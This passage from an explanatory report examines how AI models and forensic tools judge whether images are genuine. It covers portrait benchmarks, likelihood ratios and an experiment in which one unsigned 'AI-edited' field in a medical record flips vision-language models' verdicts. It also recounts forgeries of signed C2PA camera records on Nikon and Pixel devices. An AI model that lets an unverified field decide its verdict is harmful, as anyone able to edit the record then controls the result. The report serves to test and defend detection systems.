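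Adults of every age had a $c$ near zero, so although older people were less able to tell the pictures apart, they were no more inclined to either answer. The models' $c$ ranged from −1.10 for claude-opus-4.8, which answered "AI" 87 per cent of the time, to +1.45 for Meta's llama-4-maverick, which accepted almost everything as real. The model claude-fable-5 was the best at telling the portraits apart, with a $d'$ of 3.41 compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties, but it lost that advantage in the accuracy ranking because it leaned towards answering "AI" ($c$ = −0.97).

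The choice of labelled examples also affected the models' answers. Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different examples. Across all six runs, the average model changed its answer at least once on 25.7 per cent of the portraits. The lowest rate was 11.4 per cent, for claude-fable-5. Even gpt-5.6-sol's balanced accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent in one run.

Some of these changes were random, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. When four of the June models received the same prompt again about two weeks later, claude-sonnet-4.6 changed 1.5 per cent of its answers and gpt-5.5 changed 9.1 per cent. With new examples, they changed 6.8 and 11.4 per cent. The examples clearly influenced claude-sonnet-4.6, but most of the changes in gpt-5.5 would have occurred anyway. A developer can measure both effects by asking about the same picture several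 times.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. Models mentioned overly smooth skin or surfaces in 49 per cent of their explanations. Among AI images, answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than average, but among real photographs they were right 78 points less often. Models that answered "AI" tended to describe the face as too smooth, whether or not they were right. The specific details they cited did add a little information. Among "AI" verdicts, those that cited smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. Almost half the human participants said they used intuition, but none of the models' 3,738 explanations mentioned intuition or expressed uncertainty.

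### From a verdict to a likelihood ratio

The table uses this study's counts to show how much weight each model's answer deserves on these portraits. For each answer, it gives the ratio in favour of what the answer asserts, calculated as before.

| | AI images called AI | Real photographs called AI | Balanced accuracy | Ratio for "AI" | Ratio for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 115 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 92.8% | 58 | 7.6 |
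| claude-fable-5 | 132 of 132 | 15 of 66 | 88.6% | 4.4 | at least about 34 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 127 of 132 | 45 of 66 | 64.0% | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| llama-4-maverick | 24 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 58.3% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% | 5.9 | 5.6 |

When gpt-5.6-sol, one of the two leading models, labels a portrait AI, the odds that the portrait is AI-generated rise about 58-fold, compared with about fourfold for claude-fable-5, the other leading model. But claude-fable-5 never labeled an AI portrait real, so its "real" label is stronger evidence than gpt-5.6-sol's. Llama-4-maverick had the lowest balanced accuracy of all 19 models, but its "AI" label still seems to be stronger evidence than claude-fable-5's, because it rarely uses that label and seldom applies it to a real photograph.

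The figure of 58 is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. With one error in 66 photographs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 8 per cent, which puts the ratio between about 11 and more than 300. For claude-fable-5, a similar calculation gives a range of roughly 3 to 7. In a follow-up run with maximum reasoning effort, gpt-5.6-sol raised no false alarms, but this doesn't establish that it never would, since a model with a true rate of 4 per cent would also raise none in 66 photographs about one time in fifteen.

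The ratios also come from one run with one set of practice pictures. In the five other runs, claude-fable-5 scored 91.9 per cent on average. If it still identified every AI image in those runs, its false-alarm rate was about 16 per cent and the ratio for its "AI" verdict was about 6.

Much of claude-fable-5's weakness may be correctable, because it comes from the lean towards "AI" and not from poor discrimination. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, a model with a $d'$ of 3.41 and no lean would catch about 96 per cent of AI portraits and wrongly flag about 4 per cent of real ones. Its "AI" verdict would then have a ratio of about 22. To remove the lean, a developer would need a usable confidence score and a labelled set of pictures for choosing a new cut-off.

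Models' confidence scores are improving but are not yet precise enough to take at face value. Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points for llama-4-maverick. The average confidence of gpt-5.6-sol almost exactly matched its accuracy, while claude-fable-5 was slightly underconfident. But confidence scores help a user decide which answers to doubt only if they are lower for wrong answers, and most of the June models were about equally confident when right and when wrong. In July, claude-fable-5 was on average 9 points more confident when it was right, and gpt-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, was 12 points more confident.

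How a developer asks for the number also matters. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) asks a GPT-5.6 model for the probability that an image is AI-generated or manipulated with AI, and tells it not to assume any particular share of fakes. If we treat the model as starting from even odds, an answer of 90 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, which an application could combine with a more realistic prior. The developer would first have to check on labelled pictures that answers near 90 per cent are about nine times as common among fakes as among real ones.

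### Other tests of models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since July, but the available benchmarks mostly cover older ones. *Beyond Generation* (October 2026) tested six models on faces from seven generators. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, at 78.8 per cent. Faces made by Gemini 3 were the hardest, and the six models detected an average of 50.4 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues used pictures from July 2025, so their results can't show how the July 2026 models would do on these newer faces.

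Results were worse in a test outside portraiture. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collected 600 AI images already in circulation and ran 24 systems on them: ten visual detectors, six vision-language models with forensic training and eight general-purpose models. For 222 of the images, at least three-quarters of the systems labelled the image real. For 96 images, at least three-quarters of the systems in each of the three groups were wrong. One of these 96 showed an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper, and another was a collage that placed a football official at two matches.

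When systems share failures like these, ten "real" verdicts may be little better evidence than one. But different kinds of system catch different fakes. Of the 94 images that every visual detector missed, Gemini caught 45 and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caught 32. The detector B-Free caught 79 images that Gemini missed. A developer adding a second system should therefore prefer a different kind, and should check that its extra false alarms don't cancel out the gain.

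### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks usually contain about as many fakes as genuine images, so their accuracy figures don't apply to settings where fakes are rare. *AIGI-26* (2026), for example, has 126,600 genuine images and 126,600 AI images, including some from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

False-alarm rates depend on which genuine photographs a benchmark uses, and they can be too low if a model was trained on those photographs. Kim and colleagues warn that their real portraits come from a public dataset and that all their test pictures had been online since August 2025. Either could have inflated the models' scores.

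Most benchmarks also sort every picture into "real" or "AI", so they leave out mixtures, such as a real photograph of the bridge to which a forger has added a crack with AI. Zhou and colleagues found that their classifier was excellent at detecting entirely generated images but poor at detecting local edits like the crack. A "real" verdict from such a detector is therefore very weak evidence that the crack was there.

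Benchmark designers know or can look up which generators made most of their test images, but a model judging an upload doesn't have this information, and the generator may be newer than every image in the benchmark. The developer can estimate how much this matters by leaving images from the newest generators out of the training data and testing on them, as Gushchin and colleagues did with many of their generators. Even this test can't include generators released after it was built.

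Nobody in these tests chooses images to defeat a particular detector. The competition's distortions were severe but random. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine photographs. A genuine photograph is then 9.9 times as likely as a fake to be judged "real". If a forger makes ten versions of the bridge scene, without altering any of them to fool the detector, they can run them all through it and post one that passes. If each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the forger succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, and the ratio for "real" falls from 9.9 to 1.5.

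## Experiments that give models evidence from outside the picture

In the benchmarks above, models and detectors were given only the pixels. In practice, pictures often come with text about their origin, and an application may add a tool's findings. A few researchers have tested how models respond to such evidence, mostly by keeping the picture the same and changing the evidence that comes with it.

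### One changed field in a medical record

An insurer might give a model an X-ray with the patient's record and ask whether the X-ray is genuine. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single field in the record could change the model's answer.

The genuine images were 500 chest X-rays from the public NIH Chest X-ray14 collection, 500 photographs of skin lesions from the public ISIC2019 collection, and 200 children's chest X-rays from a private collection that is unlikely to be in models' training data. A Google image editor made a fake version of each image by changing it to show a different diagnosis. A second Google model checked that the new diagnosis was visible and the anatomy plausible, and a clinician reviewed the edits that passed.

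Each model judged every image under five conditions:

| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Image only | The image |
| Base record | The image, the patient's basic details and the diagnosis |
| Hospital | The same, plus "Source: Hospital" |
| AI-preprocessed | The same, plus "Source: AI-preprocessed" |
| AI-edited | The same, plus a Source field naming Nano Banana, Google's image editor |

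The Source field was plain text with no signature. The 17 models were five medical ones, five general-purpose ones with downloadable weights, five commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, and two that their developers had trained to detect fakes. Each model worked through a checklist of visual features such as texture and noise, looked for contradictions, and then gave two verdicts. The first verdict, which determined the score, could draw on everything, while the second was supposed to rest on the image alone.

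With the base record, most models correctly accepted most of the genuine images. Adding the AI-editing tag, which was false for these images, lowered accuracy by an average of 61.1 percentage points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 97.6 per cent to zero on the NIH X-rays, so it rejected all 500. The Gemini models also fell to nearly zero. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy dropped sharply on all three collections, while the 8B version's fell much less. The vaguer "AI-preprocessed" tag lowered accuracy less. It is also less clearly false, since a hospital might use AI to reduce noise in a genuine scan.

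The AI-editing tag was true for the fake images, and it raised the share of them that models caught by 59 to 64 percentage points, depending on the collection. It did this without making the models better at seeing edits. Many had caught few fakes from the image alone, and some caught even fewer when given the base record. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, caught 32.4 per cent of the fake skin images without the base record and 10.0 per cent with it.

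The "Hospital" tag hardly affected verdicts on genuine images, which most models already accepted. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's detection of fake children's X-rays from 19 to 12 per cent, but on average it barely changed the share of fakes caught in the other two collections. Chiu and colleagues also found that the tag reversed correct "fake" verdicts at average rates of 46 to 75 per cent, but these rates come from small numbers of images. Where the overall share of fakes caught stayed the same, about as many fakes must have gone from missed to caught as from caught to missed, so much of the movement may have been random.

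When the AI-editing tag made a general-purpose or commercial model reject a genuine image, the model's second verdict, based on the image alone, was often still "real". Medical models more often changed both verdicts. Smaller models were also more likely to change their checklist answers, reporting different visual features in the same image. A reader couldn't tell from those answers that the tag had caused the change.

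Similar effects occur outside medicine. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) places a single false sentence beside odd, AI-generated scenes and calls a model's deference to the text "contextual sycophancy." The cue can also be visual. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that an image of a news outlet's logo was enough to reproduce models' ranking of outlets by credibility, although anyone can paste a logo onto a picture.

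### When following the record is reasonable

MedGemma had no way of knowing that the tag was false, so its drop to zero isn't clearly a failure. Chiu and colleagues attached each tag to genuine and fake images alike, so within the experiment it had a likelihood ratio of 1. An "AI-edited" tag in real hospital records is probably more informative. Someone committing insurance fraud has no reason to put that tag on a forged X-ray, but staff also have little reason to put it on an untouched one. If 10 per cent of edited images carried the tag honestly and 1 in 1,000 genuine images carried it by mistake, the ratio would be 100 in favour of "fake".

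Many of the models also had little visual evidence to weigh against the tag. InternVL3.5-14B caught only 9.6 per cent of the fake skin images when it saw the image alone. Even if it had accepted every genuine image, its "real" verdict would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.904, or about 1.1. Similarly, in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), three of four leading models caught at most 5 per cent of synthetic legal evidence from two new generators. A model that detects so few fakes should give a moderately reliable record more weight than its own visual impression.

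The forced choice between "real" and "fake" also hides how much the models' confidence changed. A model's accuracy on genuine images would fall from perfect to zero whether its confidence that each one was real dropped from 60 to 40 per cent or from 99 to 1 per cent. The smaller drop might be a sensible response to an unverified tag, but the larger one would be hard to defend.

MedGemma still made a serious error, because it let an unsigned field determine its verdict on every image. Anyone who can edit the record can then control the result. A false AI tag wouldn't help a fraudster, but someone could use one to block a legitimate claim. When a scan looks genuine but an unverified field labels it as AI-edited, a model should report the conflict and ask who filled in the field. The experiment's answer format didn't allow this.

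### A remedy that removes the field

Chiu and colleagues propose a procedure called Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment, which has four stages:

1. A second language model reads the record without the image and flags any field that could settle the question by itself, such as Source.
2. The vision-language model judges the image twice, once with the original record and once with the flagged value replaced by "Unknown". If the two verdicts differ, the procedure treats the field as a confirmed shortcut.
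3. The vision-language model judges the image with no record at all, and gives its confidence as high, medium or low.
4. A fixed rule chooses the final verdict. If the second stage confirmed a shortcut and the model's visual confidence was medium or low, the rule takes the verdict from the "Unknown" version. Otherwise it takes the image-only verdict.

They tested it on cases that a model got right with the base record but wrong after a tag appeared. The table compares it with telling the model to ignore the Source field and with using the image-only verdict from the third stage.

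| Model and tag | Images | Cases | Told to ignore the field | Image only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | NIH X-rays | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | Skin | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | Children's X-rays | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | NIH X-rays | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
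| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | Skin | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | Children's X-rays | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Telling a model to ignore the field mostly failed, so developers shouldn't rely on such an instruction. Withholding the record worked far better. It accounted for most of the procedure's success with MedGemma-27B and all of it with Lingshu-7B, another medical model.

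The choice of cases makes the procedure look better than it is. Every selected case was one the model had judged correctly from the base record, and replacing the tag with "Unknown" gives it something close to that record again. MedGemma had also accepted 97.6 per cent of the genuine NIH X-rays at first, and the 488 in the test set are exactly 97.6 per cent of 500. That test set therefore seems to contain no fakes, and a program that always answered "real" would have scored 100 per cent on it.

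In every selected case, Lingshu's verdict had changed when the tag appeared, yet replacing the tag with "Unknown" changed the verdict in only 18 to 20 per cent of them. Either many of the original changes were random, or "Unknown" in a Source field also leads the model to treat the image as less reliable. Running the same prompts repeatedly would help to distinguish these explanations.

The main weakness appears when a fake X-ray carries a true AI-editing tag. The model correctly answers "fake" when it sees the tag, but may well answer "real" when the tag is replaced with "Unknown", because the edit is hard to see. The procedure then confirms a shortcut and discards the correct answer, leaving two others that are both likely to be wrong. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes confirmed shortcuts even when they are correct. It would treat a validly signed statement the same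 way, because no stage checks whether anyone has verified the field.

A better approach would keep the separate visual judgment and then adjust it for the record, according to the record's reliability. Suppose the image alone leaves a 95 per cent probability that a scan is genuine, which is odds of 19 to 1. If an unsigned AI-editing tag has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of "fake", the probability falls to 66 per cent, and a person should check the scan. If a validator confirms that a listed signer declared the edit, and that declaration has a ratio of 1,000, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. These ratios are invented, and a developer would have to estimate real ones. An application can do this calculation outside the model, so the result wouldn't depend on whether the model obeys an instruction about a field.

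### Recorded place and time in news stories

A record of where and when a photograph was taken can expose an old picture passed off as new. This kind of misuse is common. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) cites research that found out-of-context pictures in over 40 per cent of online misinformation with images, and AI-generated media in about 30 per cent.

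Peterka and Bohacek built their News Media Provenance Dataset to test whether language models can use an image's recorded place and time. Few news pictures have signed records, so they simulated the records. Four annotators read 200 news articles and estimated where and when each main image was taken. ChatGPT-4o then invented unrelated places and dates. The researchers used both sets of details to make versions of each article with the place and date both right, one wrong or both wrong. They left out details the annotators couldn't determine, which gave 637 items. They wrote the details into the image files with C2PA software.

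Six models read each article's title and text and judged, without seeing the picture, whether the recorded place and time each fitted the story.

| Model | Place judged correctly | Time judged correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81% | 57% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77% | 58% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 47% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69% | 56% | 36% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 64% | 48% | 30% |
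| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 42% | 24% |

Each detail fits the article in about half the versions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 per cent. Compared with that baseline, the models were useful on places and nearly useless on dates. In one example, the article reported that a man was attacked outside a restaurant in Albany on 29 May 2024, and the simulated record gave Albany and May 2024. ChatGPT-4o accepted the place but rejected the date, partly because the article also described the victim's recovery in June.

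Labelling errors may explain part of the poor performance on dates. The four annotators all read the same five articles, and they gave the right place 80 per cent of the time but the right date only 56 per cent of the time, even when dates one unit too early or too late counted as right. A model could be marked wrong for correctly rejecting an annotator's mistaken date. The models tested are also older, and newer ones may handle timelines much better.

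The test is probably too easy on places. ChatGPT-4o was told to invent places and times absolutely unrelated to the originals, whereas someone reusing an old bridge photograph would choose a plausible one, perhaps from the same region. A model also needs to recognise when a mismatch is harmless. For example, a newspaper may illustrate a bridge's collapse with a file picture of it intact. Peterka and Bohacek note that place and date matter less for historical illustrations and generic portraits.

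When a picture has no recorded place or time, a model can search for them. *EviScene* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can use tools in several steps, which searches the web, retrieves similar images, reads sources and compares the picture with reference images. The task in its benchmark of 10,174 images is to judge whether evidence supports or refutes what each image appears to show, including the people, activities, place and time. This task addresses the event claim more directly than a forensic score does.

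### Forensic scores and a second look

*Beyond Generation* tested whether Gemini could benefit from Google's SynthID watermark in an image's pixels without a decoder. Gemini's accuracy was instead 10 per cent lower on watermarked images than on a clean comparison group. The study suggests that the watermark may have smoothed away some visible flaws.

Software can instead turn hidden traces into numbers for the model. *Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called 2CAP, which compares a questioned picture with a trusted reference. One network scores how similar their camera and processing traces are, and another scores how similar their scenes are. It also produces a saliency map, which highlights areas of the questioned picture that have no close match in the reference.

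The vision-language model first describes what has changed between the two pictures. It then receives its own answer, the two scores and the map, and can keep or revise the answer. The researchers did not train the models for this task. They tested four models on 400 pairs: 102 with harmless processing, 100 with AI retouching of features such as focus or colour, and 198 in which an edit had altered part of the scene. The table shows how often each model identified the kind of change.

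| Model | Without the evidence | With the evidence | Answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 89.8% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 77.8% | 16.8% |

All four models improved by 4.7 to 7.7 points. GPT-4o-mini revised three-quarters of its answers and gained 6 points, while GPT-4o gained nearly as much by revising 15 per cent. A high revision rate therefore doesn't reliably show that a model is using evidence well. Some revisions may have changed only the description, and the published figures don't separate corrected errors from new ones.

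The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from the evidence, because models with the scores and map got a second look, while models without them answered only once. A fairer comparison would also include a second look with no new evidence. Without the scene score, GPT-4o-mini still had a second look, the camera score and the map, but it reached only 67.2 per cent, barely above its first result, so the second look alone probably helped that model little.

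Some signals didn't help. GPT-4o-mini identified the type of change slightly more often without the map (72.7 per cent), though the difference is within the variation between runs. GPT-4o named the changed objects no better with the scene score than without it. A signal's usefulness also depended on the model. For identifying the type of change, the scene score mattered more than the camera score for both GPT models, while the camera score mattered more for both Gemini models.

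A second look can also make a correct answer wrong. In one case, a change of focal length had cropped the edges of a scene. The model correctly reported that no object had changed, but after the map highlighted the borders, it said a white object had been removed. In another case, a model wrongly reported that someone had removed a person from a picture that had undergone only harmless processing, and it repeated the claim even after a check against the scores flagged an inconsistency.

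Li and colleagues also fed the models' descriptions to a simple rule-based checker, which rejected edits to people's identity and to people or sensitive objects in the scene. With GPT-4o-mini's revised descriptions, the checker caught 25 of the 35 pairs it should have rejected, up from 18, but its wrong rejections rose from one to five. For an editor screening thousands of acceptable pictures, the extra wrong rejections might outweigh the gain.

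The scores are not calibrated. They measure similarity between features, and processing that has nothing to do with AI can produce a low camera score. Performance can also depend heavily on the test images. A separate 2CAP classifier, built on the same two networks, did well on the main benchmark but recognised only 4 per cent of camera images when genuine, retouched, altered and synthetic pictures all came from the same scenes.

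The method also needs a trusted reference picture, which a checker rarely has unless a fingerprint search finds one or a recovered record includes a thumbnail that can serve as one.

### Agents that judge several detectors

Without a reference picture, a model may have to judge the output of several detectors that disagree. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, describes a system built for this situation. It runs seven detectors on every picture. Two look for fully generated images, two for altered faces and three for local edits. Each comes with a "tool card", a short text that describes the kinds of manipulation the detector covers and how to read its output. An auditing agent examines each result and discards it if, for example, an altered-face detector has flagged a picture with no face in it. A judging agent then gives a verdict based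 on the remaining results and the picture.

The researchers compared six versions on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources outside the detectors' training and test data. The last column is the likelihood ratio for a "manipulated" verdict, calculated from their results.

| Version | Manipulated images flagged | Authentic images flagged | Ratio for "manipulated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores, no agent | 100% | 93% | 1.1 |
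| One Gemma agent for everything | 96% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Gemma auditors, judge without guidance | 98% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Gemma auditors, judge with guidance | 95% | 53% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o auditors, GPT-4o judge with guidance | 99% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Gemma auditors, GPT-5 judge with guidance | 86% | 18% | 4.8 |

The version without an agent flagged almost everything, because its overall verdict was "manipulated" whenever even one detector exceeded its cut-off. If seven detectors each wrongly flagged 32 per cent of authentic pictures, and their errors were independent, 93 per cent of authentic pictures would be flagged by at least one detector. Adding detectors to such a system catches more types of manipulation but also causes more false alarms.

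Instructing the judge to look for conflicts between detectors and to allow for errors in each reduced false alarms from 61 to 53 per cent. Replacing the Gemma judge with GPT-5 reduced them to 18 per cent, though the system also missed more manipulated images. Much of the gain came from removing a bias towards answering "manipulated". In the signal-detection terms used for portraits above, $c$ moved from about −0.9 to −0.1, while $d'$ rose from about 1.6 to 2.0.

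Even with GPT-5, the ratio is only 4.8, so if 1 per cent of pictures were manipulated, about 95 per cent of those flagged would be authentic. The judge also had to name the detector it had relied on for its verdict. In 72 per cent of manipulated cases, it both flagged the image and chose a detector suited to that kind of manipulation.

The tool cards could be more informative. The published example gives the detector's scope and cut-off but no measured false-alarm rate. *AgentFoX* (2026) gives its agent a written profile of each detector's performance and another of how reliable the detector has been on similar pictures. A likelihood ratio requires error rates for the kind of picture in question, and the second profile comes close to providing them.

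*FACT* (2026) trains an agent to decide after each tool result whether to call another tool or give a verdict, because further evidence can be redundant or misleading.

### The missing test of signature status

None of these experiments, and seemingly no published study, compares a model's response to a valid signature with its response to a failed one, a missing one or one from an unknown signer. Chiu and colleagues used only unsigned text, and Peterka and Bohacek varied the place and time but not the state of the signature. The closest agent may be AIFo (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *From Evidence to Verdict*). According to Li, Bongini and colleagues, it reasons over provenance information, metadata, detector outputs and visual cues. However, it tries to decide whether AI generated a picture, not to measure how much weight a model gives each signature state.

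Some applications avoid the problem by fixing the order of the checks in software. *Origin Lens* (2026), a mobile app, starts with the signed record. If there is none, it checks unsigned metadata and looks for an AI watermark, and the user can then run a reverse image search. It treats each later layer as less reliable. A fixed order is predictable, but this one suits origin claims better than event claims. A copy of the bridge photograph from 2016 would disprove today's story, but the reverse image search that could find it comes last.

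Work on conflicting text suggests that models would differ widely in how they use a signature. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models written scenarios in which two sources disagreed, including how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better history and which version of events the model supported. They then swapped the two histories.

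GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and the swap changed its support by 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also identified the better source almost every time, but the swap changed their support by only 33 and 6 points, respectively. Similarly, a model might correctly explain that an unknown signer deserves less trust than a listed one, but still treat the two alike.

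Instructions may help some models. Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing evidence to the prompts of three Qwen models. With the principle, the two larger models were 39 and 47 points more sensitive to a source's history than with a structured list of the evidence, but the smallest model showed no comparable effect. In the medical experiment, telling models to ignore a field failed. Getting a model to use a cue it has neglected may be easier than getting it to disregard one it has already read, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and tasks.

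A test of signature status could combine the two designs. The researcher would keep each picture fixed and change only the result of a simulated validator. Young and colleagues at Microsoft offer a ready supply of conditions: they count 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. A first experiment could use five:

| Validator's result | Reasonable effect on the claim "a camera took this" | Error the test could reveal |
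|---|---|---|
| Valid, listed signer declares a camera capture | A large rise, depending on how often such records are false | Ignoring the record |
| Intact, but the signer is unknown | Little change unless other evidence identifies the signer | Treating an intact signature as proof |
| Signature fails | No support from the statements | Believing them anyway, or assuming fraud |
| File hash differs | Little change until someone finds out what altered the file | Calling a recompressed photograph fake |
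| No record | Almost no change for a picture from an unknown source | Calling the picture fake |

The first four conditions need two versions, one declaring a camera capture and one declaring AI generation, because a model may give an admission of AI use more weight than a claim of authenticity. The same eight statements should also appear as text typed by the user, to test whether the model distinguishes a software check from a user's claim. With the no-record condition, that makes 17 prompts per picture, or 3,400 for 200 pictures. Zhang and colleagues made 24,000 requests to each model, so cost should not be an obstacle.

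The model should give a probability instead of choosing "real" or "fake". If $p_0$ is its probability that a camera took the picture before it receives the validator's result, and $p_1$ is its probability afterwards, the result had an implied likelihood ratio of

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LR}}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A rise from 60 to 75 per cent, for instance, implies a likelihood ratio of 2. The researcher can tell whether that is too low only by giving the model the relevant rates, such as the shares of genuine pictures and of fakes that carry a valid record from this signer. If 1 in 100 genuine pictures and 1 in 100,000 fakes carry one, the ratio should be 1,000, and if the rate is 1 in 100 for both, it should be 1. A model that changes its estimate by the same amount in both cases is responding to the word "valid" rather than the rates.

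Half the pictures should contain a clear visual fault, such as a bridge railing that passes through a car, to test whether a valid record makes the model overlook it. The researcher should run each prompt several times, because some answers will change by chance, and should ask the model separately how likely it is that a camera took the picture and that the bridge fell this morning. A valid camera record with no time or place should sharply raise the probability that a camera took the picture, but hardly change the probability that the bridge fell this morning.

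## Demonstrated attacks on signed records

A test like that would have to assume how often fakes carry valid camera records, because nobody has measured it. Researchers have shown several different ways to make such fakes. A signer can put a valid signature on a false statement. A trusted device can sign a picture it never took, a certificate can end up with the wrong person, and anyone can use a genuine camera to photograph a fake on a screen. Other faults lie in the C2PA specification or in the tools that check records. A model needs to tell these apart because they have different remedies. A software update may fix a signing flaw but can't stop someone from photographing a screen.

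### False statements with good signatures

A signed record can mislead even when its signature is valid and the validator that accepts it is working correctly. A local newspaper might sign the bridge photograph with a caption that wrongly dates the collapse to this morning, because its picture desk believed the person who sent it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that C2PA does not prevent legitimate signers from signing misleading statements.

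A truthful record can also be incomplete. Jia and colleagues point out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If someone adds a crack to the bridge in a program that keeps no history, then opens the picture in one that does, the second program may sign an accurate history that begins after the edit. The second program can state where unrecorded material came from, but an example in C2PA's white paper makes explicit that this is only another declaration by the signer.

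Revoking the newspaper's certificate would be pointless, since nobody has misused its key. A model should treat the caption as the newspaper's statement and weigh it by the newspaper's track record for accuracy. If the signed history starts with a file that had no provenance record of its own, the model should draw no conclusion about what happened to the picture before that.

### Nikon's week-old signing service

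On 27 August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a service for media organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. On 3 September, forum user snapsy (2025) reported in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* that the camera could attach credentials to photographs it had not taken. Photographer Adam Horshack found the flaw. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that an enrolled camera could sign a picture containing an image from an unenrolled one.

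Horshack's first signed example was a photograph of a screenshot, which left open whether the trick needed a real photograph. He later showed that it didn't by getting the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so it had never passed through the camera's lens.

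Nikon suspended the service and apologised in a statement quoted by RedShark News. It then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Neither step was enough by itself. PetaPixel explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other companies' verification sites still accepted the forged pictures.

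### The Pixel case and assurance levels

The Nikon flaw was a design mistake in a new product, but a more troubling case involved a product with the highest security rating C2PA had.

C2PA's conformance program gives each approved signing product one of two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines an assurance level as the level of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, a Level 2 product must protect its keys in hardware and supply "dynamic security evidence", meaning ongoing evidence about its condition. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the Pixel Camera app had reached Level 2, then the highest level defined, and that on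 Pixel 10 phones it would add a record to every photograph.

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid record that presented it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also linked to a forged video that YouTube had labelled as captured with a camera. The label disappeared the same day, apparently because Google removed it by hand, and Buchanan posted another forgery. Google does not seem to have published a response.

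Buchanan took control of the phone's operating system, which sent data to a separate security chip to be signed. The signing key never left the chip. Before issuing credentials, Google's servers also check a report on whether the phone's startup software is locked, comes from the manufacturer and is up to date. A phone compromised through a security flaw can still pass all of these checks. The assurance level therefore described how Google had designed the product, and could not establish the condition of a particular phone on a particular day.

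*Signing Right Away* (2025) had already described the general problem as "garbage in, gospel out", because signing software on an untrusted device can only attest to the data it receives. The Pixel case also complicates the advice from Young and colleagues to put secure enclaves in cameras, since an enclave that protects only the key will sign a fabricated picture as readily as a real one. The protection has to cover the whole route from sensor to signature.

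Buchanan concludes that nobody can realistically repair C2PA on Android. Manufacturers can patch software flaws, but well-funded groups keep stocks of unpublished ones, and many hardware weaknesses will remain in phones people already own. This is a strong argument against treating any Android camera record as proof, though it gives less support to the view that defences are useless, since he also found that a security update to one Samsung phone stopped his original attack. He chose Android because it had the top rating, so his result gives no reason to think that less well-protected cameras are safer.

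### Certificates in the wrong hands

An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge signed records without a camera, but neither Horshack nor Buchanan had to steal a key. The Pixel case came closer to a wrongly issued certificate, because Google's servers would presumably have refused the phone if they had detected its condition. Someone checking a forged record can't tell which of these methods produced it, because in each case the record comes from a listed signer and passes every check.

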